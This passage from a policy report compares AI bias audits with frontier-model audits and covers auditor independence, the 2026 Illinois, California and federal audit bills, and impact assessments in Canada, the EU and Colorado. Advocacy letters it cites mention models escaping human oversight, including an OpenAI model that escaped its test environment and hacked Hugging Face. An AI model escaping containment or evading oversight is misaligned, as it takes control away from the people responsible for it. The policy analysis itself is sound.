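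The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It begins with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

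The review with the least access had no redactions, while the deeper study had many, probably because a company that shows an auditor more has more to hide from competitors. Deeper access may therefore improve the auditor's conclusions but leave the public less able to check them. Readers then have to rely on METR's judgement and independence, which makes its relationship with Anthropic more important.

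### What the two audits can share

| | New York bias audit | Frontier developer audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One hiring tool | A company's models, hardware and decisions |
| Measure | Impact ratio | Capability tests, failure rates and the strength of a safety argument |
| Access | Applicants' results, sex and race | Models, staff and confidential records |
| Timing | Every year while the tool is in use | Before release, after major changes and, at higher levels, continuously |
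| People affected | Applicants for particular jobs | Potentially anyone, including people who never use AI |

The measures used in one kind of audit do not work for the other. An impact ratio compares groups, so a model that gave men and women equally good instructions for making a pathogen would score 1, which indicates no disparity. A test for dangerous capabilities would not reveal that a hiring tool ranks women lower. Bias audits need experts in employment statistics and law, while audits for dangerous capabilities need experts in fields such as biosecurity and computer security.

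Sharing access would not solve this, because different organizations hold the evidence. An auditor with complete access to a frontier developer still could not calculate an impact ratio for a bank that uses the developer's model to sort applications. The bank has the applicants' results, and perhaps a software vendor has some of them. Likewise, the bank's auditor would learn nothing about the developer's secret training runs.

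The legal right to access is easier to share. Auditors in both fields depend on companies that would often prefer not to help. In New York the duty to arrange an audit falls on employers, but most of them rent their software, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's training data. Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditors studied in *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) also described difficulty getting the data they needed. A statute could require whoever holds the relevant evidence, whether a hiring-software vendor or a frontier developer, to give it to an accredited auditor.

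Some publication rules could apply to both bias audits and frontier audits. A central public register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend for bias audits, would be just as useful for frontier audits. METR's practice of telling readers when a company has removed important evidence would also be useful for both. But the details of a successful test for weapons knowledge could help an attacker, whereas safety is rarely a good reason to withhold an impact ratio. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a summary while company boards and, in some cases, regulators get the full report.

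Auditors in both fields also need protection from retaliation, such as the safe harbours discussed earlier. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice. New York is a harder case because employers there say they need protection from the consequences of publishing their audits. Granting immunity to employers who publish would probably produce more audits, but it would also deprive rejected applicants of the legal claims that might have made those audits useful to them. A safety group might accept that trade-off more readily than a civil rights group would, so the two camps would have to agree on whether to accept it before asking for "safe harbours" together.

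The audits could also support each other where one product depends on another. Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, and an auditor finds no sign of bias in January. In March the developer updates the model, and the tool begins to rank applicants differently. The employer may not notice until the next annual audit. At AAL-2, a frontier auditor would check that the model in use is the one the auditors tested, and could require the developer to report changes. Vendors could then repeat the bias test after each change. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if auditors had examined the model too. They acknowledge that the audits they propose cannot replace assessments of particular uses, such as hiring.

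One audit law could thus serve both camps if it created common rights and duties for auditors and left the tests separate. (The state and federal proposals for auditing frontier developers, covered in the next section, can be judged partly by whether they do this.) A single all-purpose test would be much less useful, because it would probably end up measuring whatever was easiest to measure, and impact ratios are much easier to calculate than the failure rate of a model under attack.

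### Who licenses and pays the auditors

Because the public often cannot see the evidence, it matters who the auditors are. New York requires them to have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still hires them. An auditor who reports a ratio of 0.70 may reasonably fear losing the client. Groves and colleagues found that auditors worried vague rules would let less scrupulous people pick favourable data.

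Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for frontier audits. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company and should observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. The fee should not depend on the result. They recognise that these rules are not enough if the company can choose another auditor next time, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They hoped for progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

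These rules are hard to apply in a small field. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them and own shares in those companies. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees take on narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

Money is only part of the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September 2026, SE Gyges answered "No". The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that friendly evaluators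 can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but it does not resolve the objection about authority, because a company can end an audit that it agreed to voluntarily.

AVERI has comparable ties, although it is a think tank that promotes auditing and designs standards for it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, employs two people who co-wrote the paper on frontier auditing, which argues that audits would make AI risks easier to insure. An accrediting body would want to know about both connections, though neither discredits the proposal.

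Accreditation is perhaps the most promising thing the two camps could build together. Brundage and colleagues suggest a programme with several grades and endorsements for specialities, and a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's licence. One auditor might hold an endorsement for employment discrimination and another for biological risk, but both would follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and answer to the same disciplinary panel.

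A common profession would also make auditors less dependent on any one client's fees. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its income. To stay below 15 per cent, a firm needs at least seven clients, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues note that firms could meet such a limit more easily if they also worked for other AI companies. A firm that audited hiring software as well as frontier models could better afford to lose a developer's business, unless its hiring-software clients could just as easily switch to a more lenient auditor.

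## The 2026 audit laws and the dispute over federal pre-emption

In 2026 American legislators began to decide who may audit AI companies and what the audits must cover. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, California passed two acts about auditors, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing. Members of Congress proposed bills that would create national audits and override some state laws, which is known as pre-emption. This is a hard test for an alliance between safety and ethics groups, because Congress could give safety groups the audits they want and take away state protections that ethics groups rely on.

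### What the state laws require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Illinois added a requirement that developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

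Each developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's own bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an Illinois auditor must report, among other things, whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the state of the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

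This audit checks whether a developer has followed the plan it wrote, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied with a poor plan. The privacy assessments of Google described earlier had much the same weakness, although the Illinois act does specify which subjects a plan must cover.

Those subjects do not include discrimination. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act entirely in terms of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, safety incidents and company governance. The Illinois auditor would have nothing to report even if a hiring tool built on a frontier model rejected every woman who applied.

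The act also limits what cities can do about such a tool. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), one of its distinctive features is a clause that overrides local AI regulation and lets only the state regulate the subject. Chicago therefore probably could not copy New York City's law on hiring audits. Ethics groups obtained their audits partly through city law, and the first state law to require the audits that safety groups want has closed that route in Illinois.

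California's two acts, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, concern auditors of any kind of AI system. AB 1405 creates a public registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open it by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the list. The independence rules became weaker before passage. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final act only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit.

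SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813*, the same agency must take steps to select and regulate IVOs by January 2028. It must also set up working groups to identify standards, and report their findings to the Legislature.

Neither California act requires a company to undergo an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in July that the state had never enacted such a requirement for AI, despite many attempts. Legislators had dropped audit requirements from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, from a bill on biased health software and from two bills on companion chatbots. They evidently gave up audits easily in negotiations, whether a bill addressed the concerns of AI ethics or AI safety. Trade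 associations had argued that AI audits lacked settled standards and that qualified auditors were scarce, and the committee concluded that this was the main obstacle.

California has therefore started with the auditors and left the demand for audits until later, while Illinois has done the reverse. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier models. California may have a register of qualified auditors in 2029 but little demand for their work.

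Virginia has gone the least far. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

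| Law | What it requires | Of whom | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual independent audit from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and independence rules from 2029 | AI auditors | Any, including discrimination |
| California SB 813 | Steps to select and regulate IVOs by 2028 | A state agency and the IVOs it designates | Risks of AI systems generally |
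| Virginia HB 797 | A study of licensing | A legislative commission | None yet |

AB 1405 comes closest to the division of labour suggested in the previous section, with common rules for auditors and separate tests for each harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives both biological weapons and algorithmic discrimination as reasons for the registry. Another bill, AB 1018, would supply some of the missing demand. It would require outside audits of the developers of software used in consequential decisions about people, and in July 2026 it was waiting for a vote in the state Senate. If it passed, the people who audit such software would have to follow the same professional rules as any future auditors of frontier models in California. (Reports of a further California bill, the Assure Act, followed in December 2026.)

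The Center for Democracy and Technology published two guides to such proposals in September. In one, it warns that outside assessment could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. These warnings suggest three reasonable criteria for judging a law. Illinois does fairly well on the first, since its act covers models that a company uses only internally. It does badly on the second, because the act focuses on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, and far more people apply for jobs than will encounter such weapons. California's acts leave both questions to later legislation. The fight over SB 813 centred on the third criterion.

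The other guide, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. A legislature that orders audits without settling these questions leaves them to auditors and their clients.

### Supporters and opponents

California's legislative committees list the organisations that register a position on each bill, so one can follow the two camps over time. SB 813 began in 2025 as a very different proposal. The version examined in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence against a lawsuit, unless the harm was intentional. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an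 organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

Both industry associations and groups that wanted stricter regulation opposed this version. TechEquity Action, which campaigns for technology to benefit everyone equitably, objected jointly with a democracy group and a children's group. They argued that developers who could not be sued would have less reason to make their products safe. In their example, an armed drone accidentally shoots down a passenger aircraft, and the developer escapes liability because a private body has certified the system. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts could already take good safety practice into account, so a company that had met a sound standard did not need immunity. The bill's author softened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which injured people could try to rebut.

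By July 2026, the amended bill no longer included the immunity. Under its new terms, an audit would be relevant to a lawsuit but would not decide it. TechEquity Action, the consumer attorneys and the other public-interest groups were no longer listed as opponents.

The following table sorts the registered positions by camp. The sorting required judgement, since some of these groups work on many kinds of harm.

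| Bill and date | Safety camp | Ethics camp | Neither camp | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, April 2025 | None | Against: TechEquity Action | For: Fathom. Against: California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Children's Advocacy Institute, Consumer Attorneys of California | Against: California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet |
| AB 1405, July 2025 | None | For: TechEquity Action | For: Oakland Privacy, Transparency Coalition | Against: Business Software Alliance, California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two others |
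| SB 813, July 2026 | For: Alliance for Secure AI. For, if amended: Encode, Secure AI Project | For: Eticas | For: Fathom, Oakland Privacy, Transparency Coalition, Omidyar Network, two children's and parents' groups and others | Against: TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association. Against, unless amended: California Chamber of Commerce |

In 2025 TechEquity Action opposed certification that came with legal immunity and supported an auditor registry that offered none. It told the Senate committee that automated systems with error rates above 90 per cent had affected people's unemployment benefits and health insurance, and that independent audits might have caught the errors. It evidently objected to the immunity, and removing that provision made an agreement on audits possible.

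The final line-up is still weak evidence of an alliance. Eticas audits algorithms, so it had a commercial interest as well as a principle at stake, as Fathom did. TechEquity Action stopped opposing SB 813 but did not register support for it in July 2026. The safety groups arrived late, although the Alliance for Secure AI then endorsed both bills and, in its letter, treated the registry and the IVO scheme as parts of one system. The record shows several groups separately reaching compatible positions on the two bills, which is more than researchers in the two fields have usually managed but less than drafting or campaigning together.

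Industry groups continued to oppose SB 813 until the end. TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing different schemes and that companies would face conflicting definitions of good practice. The Business Software Alliance argued that a state's designation alone can make an auditor look credible to customers and courts, so California should not grant one unless it could ensure rigorous qualifications. Critics of audit-washing would agree, but they would be unlikely to share the Alliance's preference for relying on existing international accreditation. The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

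### Which audits the companies support

While trade associations fought the California bills, the leading developers called for audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois act. On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the company's first support for a federal audit mandate, and it backed only parts of the bill.

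Anthropic's position had grown stricter over two years. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought nobody yet knew what the standards should be. In June 2026 Amodei, its chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed an audit. The company's accompanying proposal would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, and would let them publish criticism. The company also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for their income.

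In November, two months after he called for a slowdown, Amodei set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

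The companies' support for audits is limited. In his June essay, Amodei asked for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He did not include discrimination. The Business Software Alliance, in its evidence on AB 1405, objected to compulsory audits of private companies' automated decision systems and recommended impact assessments, which developers and users can write themselves. A legislator who followed all this advice would require independent audits for catastrophic risk and self-assessment for discrimination. That would satisfy only the safety reformists, even if nobody in the industry intended to divide the two camps.

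### Three attempts at pre-emption

The first of the recent federal proposals, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large 2025 budget bill, offered neither camp anything. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate vote is weak evidence of whether an alliance would hold, because safety and ethics groups had the same reason to oppose a moratorium that came with no federal rules. Opponents of pre-emption nevertheless often take comfort in the vote.

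The next proposal offered federal audits in exchange for limits on state regulation. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would undergo audits twice a year. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft also authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would run the audit system. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models.

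Tech Times reports that the draft would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would also have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, which requires watermarks in AI-generated content. States would have kept their laws on civil rights, labour, privacy and the use of AI systems, but ethics researchers would have lost a source of information about training data. The draft might also have blocked the duties that AB 1018 would place on developers.

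Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Some conservatives disliked it too. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July the same six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is the most detailed American scheme for AI audits so far. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts their developers by size.

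A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. It would have to publish a risk plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan, much as in Illinois. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO, which would judge at least every six months whether the company's plan and safeguards were adequate. This goes beyond the Illinois act, because the IVO could find a plan inadequate even if the company had followed it.

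Under the bill, a plan is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a permissive standard. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million, so on a simple calculation the model would pass easily with expected benefits of $1 billion. An auditor might reasonably refuse to weigh a disaster in the same way as other losses, but the bill does not clearly state that disasters should be treated differently.

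The definition of harm is as narrow as in Illinois. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or escaped control. The harm from software that wrongly stopped 40,000 people's benefits would not qualify.

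The bill gives its auditors, the IVOs, strong powers and strong protection from lawsuits. IVOs could see unredacted records and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the development or use of the model. If a catastrophe happened, its victims could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Unlike the first version of SB 813, the bill gives this immunity to the auditor and leaves the developer open to lawsuits. The immunity still removes one reason for an IVO to be careful, and the main remaining sanction would be the loss of its licence.

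### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would override

Section 9 bars states and cities from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for safety disclosures, third-party audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause could therefore end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit is due.

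| Proposal | State laws it would override | What states would keep | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general | No comparable role | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, including the three frontier laws, AB 2013 and parts of SB 942 | Civil rights, labour, privacy and rules on the use of AI | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' catastrophic-risk duties under SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and similar laws | General laws, rules on the use of AI, child protection and state purchasing | No end date |

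California's laws on training data and watermarks would apparently survive because they are not mainly about catastrophic risk. New York City's hiring law, which regulates employers, would apparently survive too. Most of the rules in AB 1405 and SB 813, which regulate auditors, would probably stand, but California could no longer require developers to commission audits of catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal audit reports and sue developers who broke the federal rules.

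It is less certain that AB 1018 would survive pre-emption. Its audits concern decisions about individuals, so they fall outside the three areas. But the federal bill's list of powers that states keep protects civil-rights rules on the use of AI only if they place no substantive duties on developers regarding model development, training, evaluation or release. A company resisting AB 1018 might cite that condition. Its case would be weak, because the ban itself covers only catastrophic risk, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

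The clause also leaves a gap in safety regulation itself. The federal duties apply only to developers above certain thresholds of size and computing power, while the ban on state duties protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a small company trained a specialised biology model with dangerous abilities, federal law would not require an audit and states could not require one. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones.

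The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Their argument is stronger where state frontier laws duplicate each other, since a developer gains little by filing the same plan in three states. It is weaker where the federal bill requires nothing.

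The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Whether safety groups would take the trade

The alliance would face its most severe test if a bill offered strong federal audits for frontier models in exchange for repealing state protections against discrimination and consumer harm. Neither 2026 bill offered exactly that, but the June draft came closer because it would have ended some transparency laws useful to the ethics camp.

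At least one safety group opposed the draft bill. Roll Call quoted the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected to its pre-emption of state law, saying that states had done far more for Americans on child safety and consumer protection. This is useful evidence because the group turned down a bill that addressed its own main concern and gave other people's concerns as a reason. But it is a single statement, and the draft had little chance of passing unchanged, so the group gave up very little by opposing it.

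The FRONTIER Act would leave civil-rights laws in place, and most of the state laws it would override are ones that safety groups fought for. A safety group that opposes it may simply be defending its own victories. Ethics groups have no strong reason to campaign for or against the bill because they would lose little and gain nothing. By changing which state laws the bill would override, the sponsors made it less threatening to ethics groups and gave them less reason to help safety groups resist it.

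### Two letters in one week

On 16 September, the day after OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement, twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, and for mandatory, independent audits. They also asked Congress to set minimum rules and let states add their own, writing that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Their letter does not name the FRONTIER Act, which would meet their demand for audits but not their demand on state law.

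About seven of the twenty signatories belong to the safety camp, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI. Most of the others are consumer, democracy or technology-policy groups, such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Issue One. The conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. The ethics camp's research and advocacy organisations, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, did not. The letter is therefore evidence that safety groups have allied with general public-interest groups rather than with the ethics camp.

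The arguments come almost entirely from the safety side. The signatories write that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and they cite that summer's incidents of models escaping human oversight. They mention children's use of chatbots as another subject for Congress but don't mention discrimination. Partners in an incompletely theorised agreement would leave such reasons out, but the consumer and democracy groups signed on to the safety camp's reasons, perhaps because these seemed most likely to persuade senators after the incidents.

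The promise on state law is also vague, because the letter does not specify which laws count as strong. A safety group could keep the promise by defending SB 53 and the Illinois audits while accepting the loss of a law on hiring software. The signatories would have made a firmer commitment to each other by naming the laws they would refuse to trade away.

Five people signed as individuals. One was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which was itself at stake. Another was Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which seeks a halt to the development of superintelligence. Bourgon's signature shows that someone who works for a halt can also support audits as a minimum. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause, signed as an organisation. This makes it harder to credit the alliance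 to reformists alone.

Two days earlier, nine civil-rights, housing and consumer organisations had sent the Senate a letter objecting to a section of a different bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (Common Cause and other advocacy organizations, 2026). The section would let financial regulators exempt companies from existing laws while they tested AI products. A lender could, for example, get permission to stop collecting the data on race that regulators use to detect discrimination in mortgages. Another could get a promise that nobody would enforce the law against it, even if evidence showed it had unlawfully refused Black applicants.

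The civil-rights groups then drew on safety evidence. They described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, and they cited similar incidents that the UK's AI Security Institute and an auditing startup had reported. If companies could not contain their models in a supervised test, the groups argued, regulators should not suspend the law so that companies could experiment on borrowers. The comparison is imperfect, because a biased lending model does its harm without escaping. But the groups did use the safety camp's evidence, while the other letter did not use civil-rights evidence in return.

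Common Cause, a democracy group, was the only organisation to sign both letters. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Legal Defense Fund, UnidosUS, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the other civil-rights groups did not sign the letter on frontier AI, and no safety group signed the one on lending. A group that did not sign a letter did not necessarily oppose it. The organisers may not have asked the group, or it may have had no time to approve a text outside its usual subjects. Some groups may prefer to say nothing about a federal bill that does not affect civil-rights law.

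Such letters were also common that month. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes another, in which more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. The evidence of an alliance would be stronger if the Legal Defense Fund testified for independent audits of frontier models, or if the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbied the Senate on mortgage lending rules.

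## Whether one impact assessment can weigh both kinds of harm

Both camps also ask for impact assessments, which are meant to find harms while a system is still easy to change or drop. The ethics camp developed the method for decisions about individuals, and frontier developers now write similar documents about catastrophes. If one document could cover both kinds of harm, each camp would have a reason to defend it.

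### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, makes US federal agencies study the effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before they go ahead. It does not oblige them to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one. Legislators later extended the method to personal data. A 2002 law made US agencies write privacy impact assessments for many new information systems, and since 2018 EU law has required a similar study of high-risk data processing.

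AI Now adapted the method to automated decisions in its 2018 report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. It proposed that public agencies disclose the systems they used or planned to buy, assess the systems' effects on fairness, give outside researchers continuing access and invite public comment. People could challenge an agency that did the assessment badly or failed to correct the harm it found. The design depended on outsiders because an agency may overlook harms that its clients know well. Five years later, AI Now had come to doubt both impact assessments and audits.

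### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada has required federal departments to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that a department completes when design begins and again before the system goes live. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points can take 15 per cent off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls under.

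For example, a risk score of 90 is 53 per cent of the maximum, which falls in Level III. If the department earns 62 safeguard points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. The level determines the department's duties. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human had to make the final decision at Level III, and the head of the department had to approve the system. Neither rule applied at Level II, although the department still had to arrange an expert review.

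The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used on employment insurance claims show a score of 30, or 18 per cent, which put the system at Level I, where the duties are very light. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review or notify claimants.

A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is hard to defend because, although it is cautious for questions about safeguards, where the department gets no credit, it scores unknown risks as low. Data is the largest risk area, with 55 of the 169 points, and a department that buys a system may know little about the vendor's data.

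Departments must publish their results, which keeps part of AI Now's design, but the 2023 directive did not require a public comment period. According to a summary by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, participants in a review of the directive asked for stronger oversight and for better assessments that were easier to find.

### The fundamental rights assessment in Europe

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a written description but no score. It applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

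Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face, drawing on information from the system's provider. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, but it must update anything that has changed.

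The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, which is open to the public except for a section used by police and migration authorities. A bank does not have to publish a summary, so its customers may never see its assessment. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected or to abandon a system that looks harmful. The Article 27 duty starts in December 2027 because of the delay described earlier.

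### Colorado drops its assessments

Colorado tried to require assessments from private companies much more widely. Its 2024 act would have required companies using high-risk systems to assess the systems' risk of discrimination every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Legislators postponed the act, and it never took effect.

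President Trump singled out Colorado's AI Act in a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Within days, a judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, HR Dive (2026) reported.

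Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement. Federal pressure was only one of the causes. Polis had signed the original act with reservations, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee had recommended the changes.

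Colorado legislators removed several requirements from the state's AI law, including the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. From 1 January 2027, people will instead get a notice that a system is helping to decide their case and an explanation within 30 days if the decision goes against them. They can also correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review where this is "commercially reasonable".

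These rights help people only after a decision has gone against them. A rejected applicant can contest her own case, but nobody has to check whether the rejections form a pattern. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one employee's time.

The details were still in dispute that autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes its final rules. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. In *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

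By December 2026, Colorado had therefore never put its impact assessments into practice. The assessments concerned discrimination, so safety groups had little stake of their own in saving them.

### What California requires of frontier developers

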